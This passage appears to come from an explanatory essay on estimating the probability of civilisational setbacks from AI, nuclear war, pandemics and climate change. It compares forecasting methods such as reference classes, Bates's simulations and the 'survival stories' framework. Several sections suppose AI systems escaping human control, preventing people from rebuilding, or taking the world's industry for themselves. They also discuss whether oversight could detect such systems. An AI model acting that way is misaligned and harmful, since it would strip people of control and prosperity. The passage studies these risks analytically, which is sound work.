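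Using a single pair of later factors for every AI disaster also hides the differences among them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against applying one multiplication to every case for this reason, and they give no overall probability. An alternative is to divide AI catastrophes by route and choose factors for each. The shares and probabilities in this example are again invented, though the earlier evidence guides their order.

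| Route | Share of AI catastrophes | Collapse | Recovery of 1,000 years or more | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |
| War | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Infrastructure failure | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% |
| All routes | 100% | 22% | About 18% | 4.0% |

The contributions add up to a 4% chance of a setback, given an AI catastrophe. Multiplying this by LEAP's figures gives 0.4% for rapid progress and 0.08% for slow progress. Loss of control accounts for a fifth of the catastrophes in this example but three-fifths of the setbacks, because it alone could leave behind something that actively prevents people from rebuilding. Anyone who thinks that no AI system could maintain itself for centuries would lower the 40%. At 10%, the total falls to 2.2%.

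### The same calculation for the other hazards

An engineered pandemic leaves machines intact and usually ends within a few years, so 10% seems reasonable for each of the later factors, collapse and a long recovery. A nuclear war destroys industry directly and can cause famine far away, which justifies 30% for collapse, although the sky clears within about 15 years and southern countries might keep functioning. Climate change happens slowly, which makes a worldwide collapse less likely, but warming that lasts for millennia could slow recovery, so 10% for collapse and 30% for a long recovery would be defensible.

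The first factors below come from the 2022 tournament, because its questions about AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens were similarly worded. It had no climate question, so the 0.5% for climate change is a placeholder. A hazard could rank low for setbacks because it would kill everyone instead, so the table also gives the tournament's extinction forecasts.

| Hazard | Both later factors multiplied | Setback, using superforecasters' first factor | Setback, using specialists' first factor | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
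|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | 2.13% × 4% = 0.085% | 12% × 4% = 0.48% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 4% × 3% = 0.12% | 8% × 3% = 0.24% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 0.8% × 1% = 0.008% | 3% × 1% = 0.03% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Climate change | 3% | 0.5% × 3% = 0.015% | 0.5% × 3% = 0.015% | None | None |

Nuclear war ranks first by the superforecasters' figures, and AI ranks first by the specialists'. AI would overtake nuclear war in the superforecasters' ranking if they raised their estimate for AI from 2.13% to above 3%. An increase that small would be easy to justify, because they gave the estimate before ChatGPT was released and AI has since advanced faster than they expected.

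Several other assumptions could change the order:

- If new research showed that most soot stays low in the atmosphere, the chance of collapse after a nuclear war might fall from 30% to 15%. The superforecasters' result for nuclear war would halve to 0.06%, putting AI first.
- If an AI system that had escaped control were unlikely to keep people from rebuilding, AI's combined factor would be 2.2%. The specialists' result for AI would then be 0.26%, almost the same as for nuclear war.
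- Suppose that one engineered catastrophe in ten involved a pathogen that stayed in the soil, such as mirror bacteria, with an 80% chance of collapse and a 90% chance of a long recovery after it. The combined factor for engineered pandemics would rise from 1% to 8.1%, and the specialists' result would also be about 0.24%.
- Climate change would need a first factor of 4%, eight times the placeholder, to match nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures.

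AI and nuclear war are close enough that reasonable people could rank either first. Moving engineered pandemics or climate change to the top would take a much larger change. On the specialists' figures, even the pathogen example only raises engineered pandemics to the same probability as nuclear war, which is half of AI's 0.48%.

### Setbacks and disasters outside the formula

A slow decline might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years, so its first factor would be zero. Suppose there is a 3% chance that such a decline begins by 2100 and, if it does, a 5% chance that it ends in a thousand-year setback. That adds 0.15 percentage points, more than nuclear war contributes with the superforecasters' figures. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is risky to leave out slow decline just because nobody has forecast it.

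Permanent disempowerment could also happen without a sudden disaster. Leaving it out of the probability of a setback is correct if people stay prosperous, but the case in which AI systems keep the world's industry for themselves needs a separate estimate.

Hazards that occur together are harder to include. Two unrelated disasters rarely happen close enough in time to matter, but one disaster can cause another. Suppose a nuclear war has a 20% chance of setting off a deadly pandemic, through refugee camps and abandoned laboratories, and the two together have a 25% chance of causing a thousand-year setback. If the chance of war is 4%, the chance of a setback through this sequence is 4% × 20% × 25%, or 0.2%. Someone who considered only bombs and soot when choosing the later factors would leave this out.

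Repeated collapse belongs in the third factor because it lengthens recovery. The cyclical model in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* offers a simple way to include it, giving each new civilisation the same chances of advancing or falling back as the one before.

### Reference classes

Another way to estimate the risk is to start from how often similar events have happened. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects *reference classes*, groups of past events to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might belong. It measures how often each class led to extinction or something like it, gives less weight to the less convincing cases, and combines the results.

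| Reference class | Weighted average over 50 years | Reason to use it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a much more intelligent one arrives | 6.7% | Arguments about AI often rest on what greater intelligence can do | Animals may die out for reasons that do not apply to AI |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | AGI would clearly be an invention | People disagree about which inventions seemed threatening |
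| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | Good data exist | A faulty car is very different from an AI system with the wrong goals |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | It concerns AI directly | It stretches data on small incidents to eight billion deaths |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | They show how hard it is to kill everyone | An asteroid cannot plan |

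The figure for inventions shows how to estimate the frequency of something that has never happened. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which treats very low and very high rates as more likely than moderate ones. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). This chance is 6.25% after seven inventions but 0.6% after 81. Someone who counts "weapons" as one invention will therefore get a much higher estimate than someone who counts each weapon separately.

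Across the classes, the estimated chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. Freitas-Groff also estimates that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages of 16% to 26%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one comparison with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low probability. The highest estimates here depend on comparing humans with the animals they drove to extinction.

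Neither result is a probability of a setback, because some futures in which AI controls most resources would leave people unable to rebuild, while others would leave them rich. Reference classes are more useful here as a check on the third factor, since past societies have collapsed and recovered but nobody has observed an AI takeover.

### Bates's simulated futures

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by a charitable foundation called the Future Fund, starts from steps like Carlsmith's but concentrates on how uncertain people are about each one. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They assumed that someone had invented AGI and gave probabilities for six steps leading to an existential catastrophe. The average answers were:

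0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 18.7%

Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked a respondent's answer at random separately for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated futures had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI.

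The results lean towards low risk because one low answer makes the whole product small, and no later answer can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% depends mostly on the choice of average. If two futures are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 40% risk, the overall chance is about 20%, but the geometric mean is 2%. The ordinary mean is the better choice for a probability of disaster because 20% is the right figure to use for a bet or an insurance purchase. When a simulation draws each step independently, the ordinary mean of the results should be close to the product of the average answers, which is 18.7%. Readers of the essay put the mean of its simulations at about 9.7%, which is still six times Bates's headline figure of 1.6%.

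The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. Bates found that opinions about whether people could contain a dangerous system distinguished low-risk futures from high-risk ones much better than opinions about whether companies would want to build it.

Bates also acknowledges that the method works badly when a person's answers to different steps are linked. Suppose half of a group gives 20% for each of six steps and the other half gives 90%. Mixing their answers at random produces an average risk of 0.55^6, or 2.8%. Keeping each person's answers together raises the average to 26.6%, because the pessimists' answers multiply to 53%. People who expect AI to be easy to align may well expect it to be easy to contain too, so Bates's simulation probably contains too many futures that mix one person's optimism with another's pessimism. The simulation also assumes that people build only one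 AGI, although containing the first would not guarantee containing the next.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reverse the usual calculation. They ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and identify four possibilities:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientists never find a way to build extremely powerful AI.
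2. **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would lead to it.
3. **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four possibilities fail. Each probability assumes that the earlier possibilities have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary readers.

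| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Reader who trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Reader who trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

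The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of survival differ by a factor of only about three. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, because each possibility faces serious difficulties, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%. A ban, for example, would need countries to give up the benefits of AI while fearing that their rivals had not. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent destruction must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of preventing it if both plateaus fail, to get a risk below 5%, since 20% × 25% is 5%.

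The method is a useful corrective to lists of everything that would have to go wrong, because it makes optimists explain what they are relying on. But it has its own bias, because the result depends on how many possibilities it includes. A reader who is unsure about each of the four possibilities and answers 50% will get 6.25%, even without knowing anything about AI. With three possibilities the same reader would get 12.5%, and with five about 3%.

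The 5% also refers to a much broader outcome than a setback. It covers a few thousand years and includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The fall in population is the closest any of the three methods comes to a thousand-year setback, but Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate it separately.

### Common errors in multiplying probabilities

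Multiplying medians can give a result that few of the forecasters would accept. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of a setback if one happens. The first says 1% and 20%, the second 10% and 1%, and the third 20% and 10%. Both median answers are 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%. But the experts' own results are 0.2%, 0.1% and 2%, with a median of 0.2%. This problem does not arise in the calculations for AI above, because multiplying every expert's forecast by the same later factors leaves the median expert in the middle. It would arise if someone surveyed forecasters about the later factors and published only the medians. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median would avoid it.

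Linked steps need the same care, because the disasters most likely to cause a collapse are also the ones from which recovery is slowest. For example, half of all AI catastrophes might be mild, with a 10% chance of collapse and a 10% chance of a long recovery after it, and half might be severe, with 50% for both. Multiplying the averages, 30% and 30%, gives 9%, but the correct answer is 13%, the average of 1% for mild catastrophes and 25% for severe ones. With LEAP's 10% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of a setback would be 1.3% instead of 0.9%. Most collapses in this example follow severe catastrophes, so the third factor, the chance of a long recovery after a collapse, should be 43% instead of 30%.

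Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look impossible. Ten steps at 70% each give 2.8%, and twenty give 0.08%. The estimate for each step should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If a worldwide collapse requires electricity, food and government all to fail, giving each failure a 50% chance produces 12.5%. But once the power has been out everywhere for years, the other two failures are much more likely. Raising those two to 90% produces 40.5%. A good test is to estimate two neighbouring steps as one. If the answer changes a lot, the separate estimates probably didn't account for the earlier steps.

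Leaving out routes to disaster also makes the risk look too small, and is harder to notice. The third step in Bates's survey is that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task, which respondents thought was 62.5% likely. Bates wanted to estimate only the risk from AI that is out of control, so the calculation excludes the other 37.5%, even though it includes some of the most dangerous futures. Quoting the 1.6% as the whole risk from AI would mean treating deliberate misuse as harmless. Anyone who adds the missing routes back should still count each disaster only once.
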